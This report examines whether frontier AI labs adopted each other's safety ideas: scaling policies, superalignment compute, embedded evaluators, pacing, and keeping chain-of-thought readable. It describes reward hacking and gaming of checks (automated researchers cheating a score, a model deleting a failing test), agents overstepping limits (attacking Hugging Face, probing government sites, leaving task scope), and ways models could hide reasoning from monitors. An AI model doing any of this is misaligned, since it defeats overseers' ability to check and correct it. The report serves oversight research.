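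Laws then made part of the idea mandatory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all drew on the companies' frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research organisation, calls the frameworks a foundation for frontier AI regulation around the world. A company that publishes one now may just be obeying the law. In February 2026, Anthropic itself dropped its promise to pause.

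#### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept

All three developers identify dangerous abilities, test for them, and plan stronger safeguards for models that have them. They differ a good deal on what must happen next. The table compares early versions of their frameworks.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Abilities such as helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or doing AI research without people | Four risk areas, each rated low, medium, high or critical | "Critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
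| Required safeguards | No training or release unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | No release if a risk stays above medium after safeguards; no further development if it stays above high | A range of possible measures, with the choice left to a later response plan |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a safety group; the board can reverse them | Little detail |

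If tests showed that a new model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply its next set of safeguards before releasing the model. OpenAI would have to add safeguards until its own staff rated the remaining risk medium or lower. Google DeepMind would have to draw up a plan, but it hadn't committed to any particular measure.

The differences suggest that OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the general idea and wrote their own rules. Neither copied the most distinctive part of Anthropic's policy, its AI Safety Levels, which it loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. But all the companies kept the final decision for themselves. At Anthropic, and probably at OpenAI too, a chief executive who overruled an evaluator's objection to a launch would also be the person applying the framework.

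There is some evidence that rivals copied practices as well as documents. Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block help with biological weapons, and says that some other companies have introduced similar filters. But Anthropic has an interest in claiming influence, and a company worried about biological weapons could easily think of a filter by itself.

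### The Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to find out how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power.

The promise covered only 20% of the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company added more. For example, if OpenAI had 10,000 chips at that point, the team would be due 2,000. If the company had 200,000 three years later, those 2,000 would be 1% of the total. According to one person familiar with the team, OpenAI never told the researchers whether to expect a steady amount each year or almost all of it in the fourth year.

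Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power under any interpretation of the promise (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets. Senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, told the team about the rejections, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

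Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever, the team's most powerful advocate, stopped directing it. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. If their account is right, OpenAI overruled the team.

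#### OpenAI's defence

Five US senators later asked OpenAI whether it would honour the 20% promise. The company replied that it was still upholding the promise, which it said covered "safety-related research over multiple years", in BNN Bloomberg's (2024) paraphrase. Altman wrote that the computing power was for safety work "across the entire company", according to NDTV.

The original announcement partly supports him. OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But it had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and said its work on making current products like ChatGPT safer was in addition to this. If OpenAI counts all safety work towards the 20%, the promise becomes much easier to keep. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published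 figures that would let anyone check its progress.

#### Leike's move to Anthropic

OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned, and reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. Leike told OpenAI's staff on X that they could change the company's culture and that he was "counting on you", according to Goldman (2024).

By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic. He said he was excited to "continue the superalignment mission", Fortune (2024) reported, and that his new team would work on three subjects:

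- Scalable oversight: using AI to help people supervise AI whose work is too difficult for them to check alone.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one, as a test of whether people could guide AI smarter than themselves.
- Automated alignment research: getting AI to do the research that would make AI safe.

OpenAI hadn't rejected any of these ideas. It had planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and its alignment staff were already training AI to help people evaluate other AI and to do alignment research before the Superalignment team existed, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Anthropic had researchers working on scalable oversight before Leike joined, and Data Phoenix wrote that they would now report to him. Anthropic was already interested in the work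 and hired someone who could take it further, as companies did in Singh and Agrawal's study of inventors.

Others left OpenAI too. By August, Fortune had listed eight more departures, including the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who also went to Anthropic.

#### What continued at Anthropic

Anthropic has since combined two of Leike's subjects, by asking AI to improve weak-to-strong training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model acted as the teacher of a larger one. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

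(score after weak teaching − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the larger model could score 80% with perfect training, the gap is 20 points. A larger model that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of those points, for a result of 0.75. A result of zero would mean the larger model did no better than its teacher.

Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing results and code, and scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94), but less well on coding (0.47). When Anthropic tried that method on one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

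Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and had the larger model pick that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts. They had deliberately chosen a problem with a single clear score, which most alignment problems lack.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a follow-up from the same Anthropic fellowship programme, covered ten better-known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best automated methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. The comparison was not very even, because the people had up to eight hours each and had to propose a method in one go. Still, Anthropic is publishing experiments close to what its rival OpenAI set out to do in 2023.

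#### What continued at OpenAI

After Leike left, Altman and Brockman said OpenAI would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about future ones. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes made a case for moving the team's researchers into the main research organisation, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work beside the people building a model may hear about problems sooner, but they may also find it harder to keep their time and chips from being diverted to the next launch.

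OpenAI continued some work on the team's subjects. In June 2024 it published research, co-written by Leike, on a model that helps people find mistakes in code written by AI, which is a form of scalable oversight. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were still studying how to monitor models' reasoning at OpenAI until the company fired them in October 2026.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have promised Leike's team, or safety research in general, a fixed share of its computing power. The team's papers are public, but outsiders can't tell how often Anthropic turns down the team's requests for chips.

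## Did rivals adopt embedded evaluators and slower development?

OpenAI has adopted a limited version of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Sam Altman promised the full version on 12 September 2026, the same day Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed it. Pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development, has spread less. Several companies paused work after their own incidents and Anthropic delayed a training run, but each decided on its own.

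### How the ideas reached the chief executives

Both ideas existed before September. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, launched an auditing institute called AVERI in January 2026. He and 47 co-authors argued that credible audits of AI companies depend on deep access, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published the Pacing the Frontier letter. They wanted companies to be able to slow development, a smaller demand than an immediate slowdown. Korbak and two coauthors count 394 signatories at OpenAI. They credit one of those coauthors, Jasmine Wang, with coining the term "pacing". Amodei and two of OpenAI's research leaders also signed, so not all the signatories were dissenters.

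Also in July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves, and expected the industry to provide most of the funding. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two days earlier, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had complained about who gets to write the rules. He has accused the biggest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

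In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, as models began to help build their successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

The first of Amodei's three proposed steps was to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's other steps were common limits among companies in democratic countries, with government help, and an international effort that would include China.

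On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, published a letter signed by dozens of people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked for evaluators to have the same access as a company's internal assessors, a direct line to its board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

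Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical reason evaluators need so much access. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the company's own staff are using it. Apollo's argument implies that even testing the final version, as the evaluator in the earlier example wanted to do, would come too late for some dangers.

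On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee but is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

### What OpenAI agreed with its assessors

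In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. Apollo is studying whether models covertly work against their developers, and METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model, is helping to monitor training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

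Apollo and Transluce have both described their terms. The table compares them with Amodei's proposal, which Altman had said OpenAI would match.

| | Amodei's proposal | Apollo's pilot | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", including offices, systems and internal risk assessments | Relevant code, data, training records and unfinished models, within an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
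| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, with a follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Choice of topics | Safety practices, incidents, finished models and training | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert control | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access to staff | Not spelled out beyond "employee-like" | Only employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers who can provide context |
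| Freedom to publish | Independent, with limited restrictions | Two public reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Its own report, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Limited to confidentiality and security | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

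Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) promises a team of six inside OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers need the company's prior approval to speak to Apollo, and any follow-up questions about confidential matters must go through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). These rules would apply, for example, to a researcher reporting that an unreleased model tried to switch off a monitor during use by staff.

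Apollo can look for the attempt in OpenAI's monitoring records if they cover a model and period that both sides agreed on. If it finds the attempt, it can publish that conclusion, although OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out the log that proves it. If the records are out of scope, Apollo can publish what the researcher said only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't tell them about the monitor.

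The right to describe these limits is useful because it at least lets readers know that something is missing. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo itself because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it could make the company look bad.

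Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step but seems to have become less happy with it since. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If this brief second-hand report is right, OpenAI has narrowed a scope that was meant to include tests and internal use as well as training.

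### A first step or a retreat?

OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and plans further and longer engagements, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. It says it has to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the assessors' independence, and that the industry has no standard practice for embedded assessments yet. These are decent reasons to start small. An evaluator with a company laptop could leak or lose secrets worth billions of dollars, and OpenAI had only two months to arrange this.

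The pilots also offer outsiders much more access than they usually got before. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm or add to the evidence for the company's safety claims. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it expects to see internal information that outside evaluators generally haven't had, including the unedited reasoning of at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

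Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. It can bring a dispute directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI's own employees have no stated right to do. The committee will also receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, which Altman had promised. Mowshowitz adds that assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack channels, and that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but it had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

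Mikita Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni helped found Apollo and has his own dispute with OpenAI, so he isn't neutral, but his question was fair.

When OpenAI announced the agreements, it linked them to the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz suspects that the company is retreating from the pledge to the weaker Accord, though he hopes he is wrong. A six-week review could count as an independent assessment under the Accord, but it wouldn't be "ongoing", as Altman pledged. Although OpenAI's case for a staged start is reasonable, Altman's pledge didn't include one.

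Transluce's planned 2027 follow-up should be a better test. OpenAI says the follow-up will include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which is where managers overrule safety staff.

### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026 because something had gone wrong. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, then used the failures to build new tests and monitoring.

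OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models after disclosing that agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). It also decided not to release its next Astra model, which hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks.

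Anthropic also had incidents that summer. It halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These pauses delay work and probably cost money, but the company returns to full speed once it fixes the fault. Pacing, by contrast, would require it to slow down even when nothing has gone wrong.

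### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has come closest to slowing development. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security or safety incident prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

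Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, which gives people some time to study the model first. Researchers can still use the model for safety work straight away. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

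Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Only Anthropic knew the original date, and it will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to start. In October, before its shares began trading, it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and it kept releasing products in the meantime. The blogger accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors in a prospectus.

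Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the measures but thinks they are far too small. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States doesn't have nearly that long a lead over China, so he wants a pause and then an international deal. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

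### Google, Meta and xAI

In September, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) from Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that isn't a strong source. That doesn't look like a slowdown, but companies train models well before releasing them, so Google may still have slowed development. Anthropic also released models that autumn.

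Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. But its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord, which committed them to some form of outside auditing, but not to employee-like access for evaluators or a limit on the speed of development. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress to impose both on every frontier company. He argued that voluntary measures weren't enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

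### How much credit do the dissenters deserve?

The Hugging Face attack probably explains the timing better than anything else. Amodei and Apollo both used it to argue for embedded evaluators. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention and came only days before Amodei's essay, but METR's findings about the attack were part of what had alarmed him. Some of the influence credited to Coxon therefore came from the attack and the people who investigated it. Tomek Korbak, who had argued for more outside access, also helped produce the evidence for it as METR's contact at OpenAI.

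Political pressure mattered too, but it seems to have come too late to prompt OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced the agreements, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But according to Balesni, the auditors were already negotiating around the start of October, within days of the White House Accord. Altman's pledge is therefore more likely to have started the talks than either the lawsuit or the Accord.

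Executives' own views are harder to separate from those of their staff. Amodei signed the July letter and had the authority to act on it, so nobody needed to overrule or pressure him. There's also no public sign that Anthropic or OpenAI had refused to consider pacing before then. Staff may have made it safer for Amodei to say in September what he already believed, and the 394 signatures at OpenAI showed Altman that many of his employees would welcome a similar answer.

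Amodei thinks recruits can spread a practice to the companies they turn down. He asks those who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the other companies so, and says that "almost without fail" those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name the practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters. Amodei hasn't shown that recruits spread embedded evaluators this way, and Altman endorsed them too soon after the announcement for recruits to have influenced him in between.

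The dissenters' strongest claim to credit is that they already had proposals when the attack happened. The attack made it obvious that something was wrong at OpenAI, but it didn't show that the remedy was to put evaluators inside the company or to slow development everywhere. Brundage had argued for deep access since January, and Wang and her colleagues had argued for pacing since at least July.

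## Did rivals agree to keep their models' reasoning readable?

As of December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have accepted a binding limit on designs or training methods that make a model's reasoning harder to read. Researchers at several of these companies had backed the goal of keeping reasoning readable in 2025, and in October 2026 OpenAI said the whole industry needed a commitment.

### Why written reasoning helps

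Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example asks a model to repair a faulty program, and the model deletes the test that the program was failing. She can see the deletion in a log of the model's actions. The written reasoning may also show her whether the model treated the test as out of date or was looking for the quickest way to pass, and she would fix those two problems differently.

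A second AI system can automatically read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. For example, when models fall for instructions planted on a web page, their reasoning often shows it, with lines such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*).

The reasoning text is informative partly because models need it. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a stack of layers in one direction. To get a result from the last layers back to the first, the model has to write it down and read it again, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Models also tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks, which they could often do without writing, but this habit is less dependable than the need to write on harder ones.

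Models mostly reason in ordinary language because they learned from human writing. Korbak (2025) treated this as luck in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Developers also tend to reward reasoning models only for the final result, so the models have no direct incentive to make the steps look good.

### How it could be lost

Grading a model's reasoning during training is the most obvious way to make it less useful for monitoring. If a company penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions deleting a test, the model may learn to delete the test without mentioning it. Even rewarding brevity could remove steps that a monitor needs.

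The pressure can also be indirect. Much of the same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people may change the reasoning too. Very long training that rewards only correct results could make the reasoning drift away from normal English, because nothing in that training requires it to be readable.

A new design called latent reasoning could make models' reasoning even less readable. Some experimental models use it to carry out extra steps of reasoning in internal numbers before they write any text. A model that could do this indefinitely might not need to write out its reasoning.

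### From a paper to a proposed limit

When the position paper came out in July 2025, Tomek Korbak worked for the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni for Apollo Research. Their co-authors included eleven people from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from Meta, but none from xAI. They wrote as individuals, so the paper didn't commit their employers to anything.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train or release. But their proposal allowed a developer to choose a less readable design if it documented the decision, or to accept slightly less readable reasoning in exchange for a much better-behaved model.

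Korbak, Balesni and their co-author Jasmine Wang all later joined OpenAI, but the company already valued readable reasoning, so they can't have introduced the idea there. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also co-wrote the paper. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he explains that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its early model o1-preview from users mainly to avoid pressure to tidy it up, and also to stop rivals from training their models on it.

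In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than earlier ones. Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He thought one cause was that models now mix reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling what appears in their reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything.

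Press reports linked the decline to Astra's design, which processes the same text more than once before the model writes. Pachocki replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and OpenAI staff said the design wasn't the main cause. The public had no independent figures to check these claims against.

Meanwhile, Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree on limits. In their letter after the dismissals, Korbak and colleagues said senior people at OpenAI had supported this work. They recommended that no company proceed with developments that further reduce monitorability while companies rely on it for safety.

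In a reply printed by Financial Express, OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". This is weaker than the recommendation, because OpenAI didn't promise to hold back a less readable model in the meantime.

OpenAI continued the research. On 10 November it published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which lists Korbak as a co-author for work he did while at the company. The study measured how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write, as rough indicators of monitorability. Better initial training and some design changes improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through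 their reasoning as companies scale them up.

### What each company had promised

A company can endorse research into readable reasoning without having to change anything. A training rule affects what staff do, for example by forbidding them to grade a model's reasoning. If a company publishes measurements, outsiders can see whether readability declines, but the company can still release the model. A binding limit would stop it from training or using a model whose reasoning fell below an agreed standard.

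The table shows the situation in December 2026. "None found" means no public statement is known, although a company could have an internal rule.

| Company | Research endorsement | Training rule | Published measurement | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six authors on the 2025 paper; company support for an industry-wide commitment | Tries not to supervise reasoning | Its own tests, most of them available to others; reported Astra's decline | None; mentions a limit without defining it |
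| Anthropic | Five authors | None found; has reported putting training pressure on reasoning by accident | Staff research on whether reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer | None found |
| Google DeepMind | Eleven authors | None found | A measure of how much reasoning a design can hide | None found |
| Meta | One author | None found | None found | None found |
| xAI | No authors | None found | None found | None found |

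OpenAI has made the strongest public commitments, though they are loosely worded. Pachocki wrote that the company had "strived to maintain" its rule against supervising the reasoning, which allows for lapses. In Astra's system card, OpenAI said it wouldn't accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to check that a model is aligned. It didn't specify the limit, so outsiders couldn't tell if the company crossed it.

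OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests in December 2025. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) then released code for scoring the results and most of the test data, so a rival could run much the same tests on its own models.

Cost is a weak reason not to measure how readable a model's reasoning is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate legibility (how easily people can follow the reasoning) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning is included).

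The White House Accord's four points, as listed in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, don't mention readable reasoning. They include monitoring models' alignment during training and use, but a company could try to comply by watching only what its models do.

### Why wait for a rival?

A company can want a limit and still refuse to adopt it before its rivals do. Suppose companies A and B can each keep their models' reasoning readable or switch to a faster design that hides it. The table gives invented annual profits in billions of dollars, after subtracting the cost of any accidents that better monitoring would have prevented. In the first version, a company that switches alone takes customers from its slower rival. In the second, it still takes those customers but must spend $3 billion more on pay to stop worried researchers from moving to the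 rival that kept its reasoning readable.

| A's choice | B's choice | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 |
| Hidden | Readable | A 7, B 1 | A 4, B 1 |
| Readable | Hidden | A 1, B 7 | A 1, B 4 |
| Hidden | Hidden | A 2, B 2 | A 2, B 2 |

In the first version, A does better by switching whatever B does. It makes 7 instead of 5 if B stays readable, and 2 instead of 1 if B switches. The same is true for B, so both switch and make 2, although each would have made 5 if both had stayed readable. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking its own.

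In the second version, A does better to stay readable if B does, getting 5 instead of 4, but better to switch if B switches, getting 2 instead of 1. Its choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B staying readable. A expects 5*p* + (1 − *p*) if it stays readable and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) if it switches, so it should stay readable only when *p* is above one half. If *p* is 40%, A expects 2.6 from staying readable and 2.8 from switching, so it will switch even though it would prefer that neither company did.

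Verification can solve this second problem almost by itself. If an inspector's report raises A's estimate to 90%, A expects 4.6 from staying readable and 3.8 from switching.

In the first version, A would still be tempted to cheat, but inspections can limit how long it stays ahead. Suppose A switches secretly in January, and an inspection in July leads B to switch too. A makes 3.5 in the first half of the year and 1 in the second. The total of 4.5 is less than the 5 it would have made honestly, whereas without the inspection it would have made 7. This assumes B can switch at once, but B might have to train a new model first, which would keep A ahead for longer.

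Outsiders can't easily tell which version is closer to the truth. Pachocki wants "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. In either version, a company would have reason to welcome such rules, because they would bind its rivals too. OpenAI's support for an industry-wide commitment is therefore weak evidence that it would keep its models' reasoning readable if Anthropic or Google didn't.

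### What would an inspector check?

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report "opaque serial depth", a measure from Google DeepMind. This is roughly the longest chain of steps a model can carry out without writing anything readable. Companies would report it for all their strongest general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, because a bad design is easier to drop early. They would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, and outside experts would review the evidence about every six months.

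Outside reviewers might not need to see the secret designs. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees could be enough to verify the reported depth, provided staff could also blow the whistle directly to the reviewers. Embedded evaluators could do this job. But the check would only work if employees were willing to talk, and OpenAI's dismissals in October may have made them less willing.

Redwood's plan would expose a decline without forbidding it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposed a limit in an online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is a nickname for latent reasoning). Companies would use a model internally only if it still couldn't complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. They could use any design that passed this test. Hubinger suggested starting with a joint statement instead of a full ban.

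Another participant preferred to ban the risky designs outright, because a test of the finished model comes too late. By then staff have put months of work into the model and want to use it, so they will argue over whether the test was fair. Retraining would be extremely expensive. The tests also cover only misbehaviour that people already know to look for.

Hubinger answered that it's easier to get a design withdrawn once there is clear evidence of harm. The other participant worried that the evidence could take several generations of models to appear if a design made hidden reasoning improve faster without causing an immediate jump. By then, a company might depend on the design too heavily to give it up. The participant suggested combining the two approaches.

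### The case against a fixed limit

A rule that companies must never train a model's reasoning would ban a useful method along with the harmful ones. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. This improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable through other training. A narrower rule could allow the method, but inspectors would find that rule harder to check. Korbak and colleagues had themselves warned in 2025 that firm commitments might get in the way of better safety methods.

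Readable reasoning may also be too weak a safeguard to build an agreement around. Harmless-looking text doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the model may not write down all of its reasoning, and some dangerous actions don't require much reasoning. If models keep getting better at working without written steps, a ban on designs that hide reasoning would slow the safeguard's decline but wouldn't stop it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued publicly in September that the technique was too brittle for the industry to coordinate around.

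Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that the fact that a tool will eventually fail is no reason to break it while it still works and has no replacement. The Hugging Face inquiry supports him. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said they had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened, and that the investigation would have been greatly undermined if that reasoning had been hidden.

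## Why do rivals decline a safety idea, or drop it later?

A company may decline a rival's safety idea because it thinks the idea is wrong, or because it likes the idea but won't accept the disadvantage of adopting it alone. Outsiders can partly tell which reason applies by asking whether the company would accept a law that imposed the same rule on everyone.

A rival may decline a safety idea because it fears falling behind competitors or because it doubts the idea is worthwhile. Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example joins a rival and asks it to test the final version of every model, which would take two weeks. If the chief executive refuses but would welcome a law requiring the tests, he is mainly worried about losing time to competitors. If he would oppose the law too, he may think the tests aren't worth the delay even when every company runs them. His stated view of the law can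 mislead, though, because a company can safely praise a law that it expects never to pass. Joshua Achiam objected to the idea itself when he argued at OpenAI that readable reasoning was too brittle a safeguard to coordinate around. Most of the refusals below mix both reasons.

### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter in April 2018 saying Google shouldn't be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract lapse in March 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, or surveillance tools that broke international norms.

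Other companies took up the work on Maven. Palantir, which makes data analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, became the main contractor, and Microsoft, Amazon and the weapons start-up Anduril also won contracts. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract for Maven software, and a year later the Defense Department raised the contract's maximum value to about $1.3 billion.

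The protesters kept their own work out of drone warfare for several years, which was a success if that was their goal. Google's withdrawal made little visible difference to the broader goal of keeping AI out of drone warfare.

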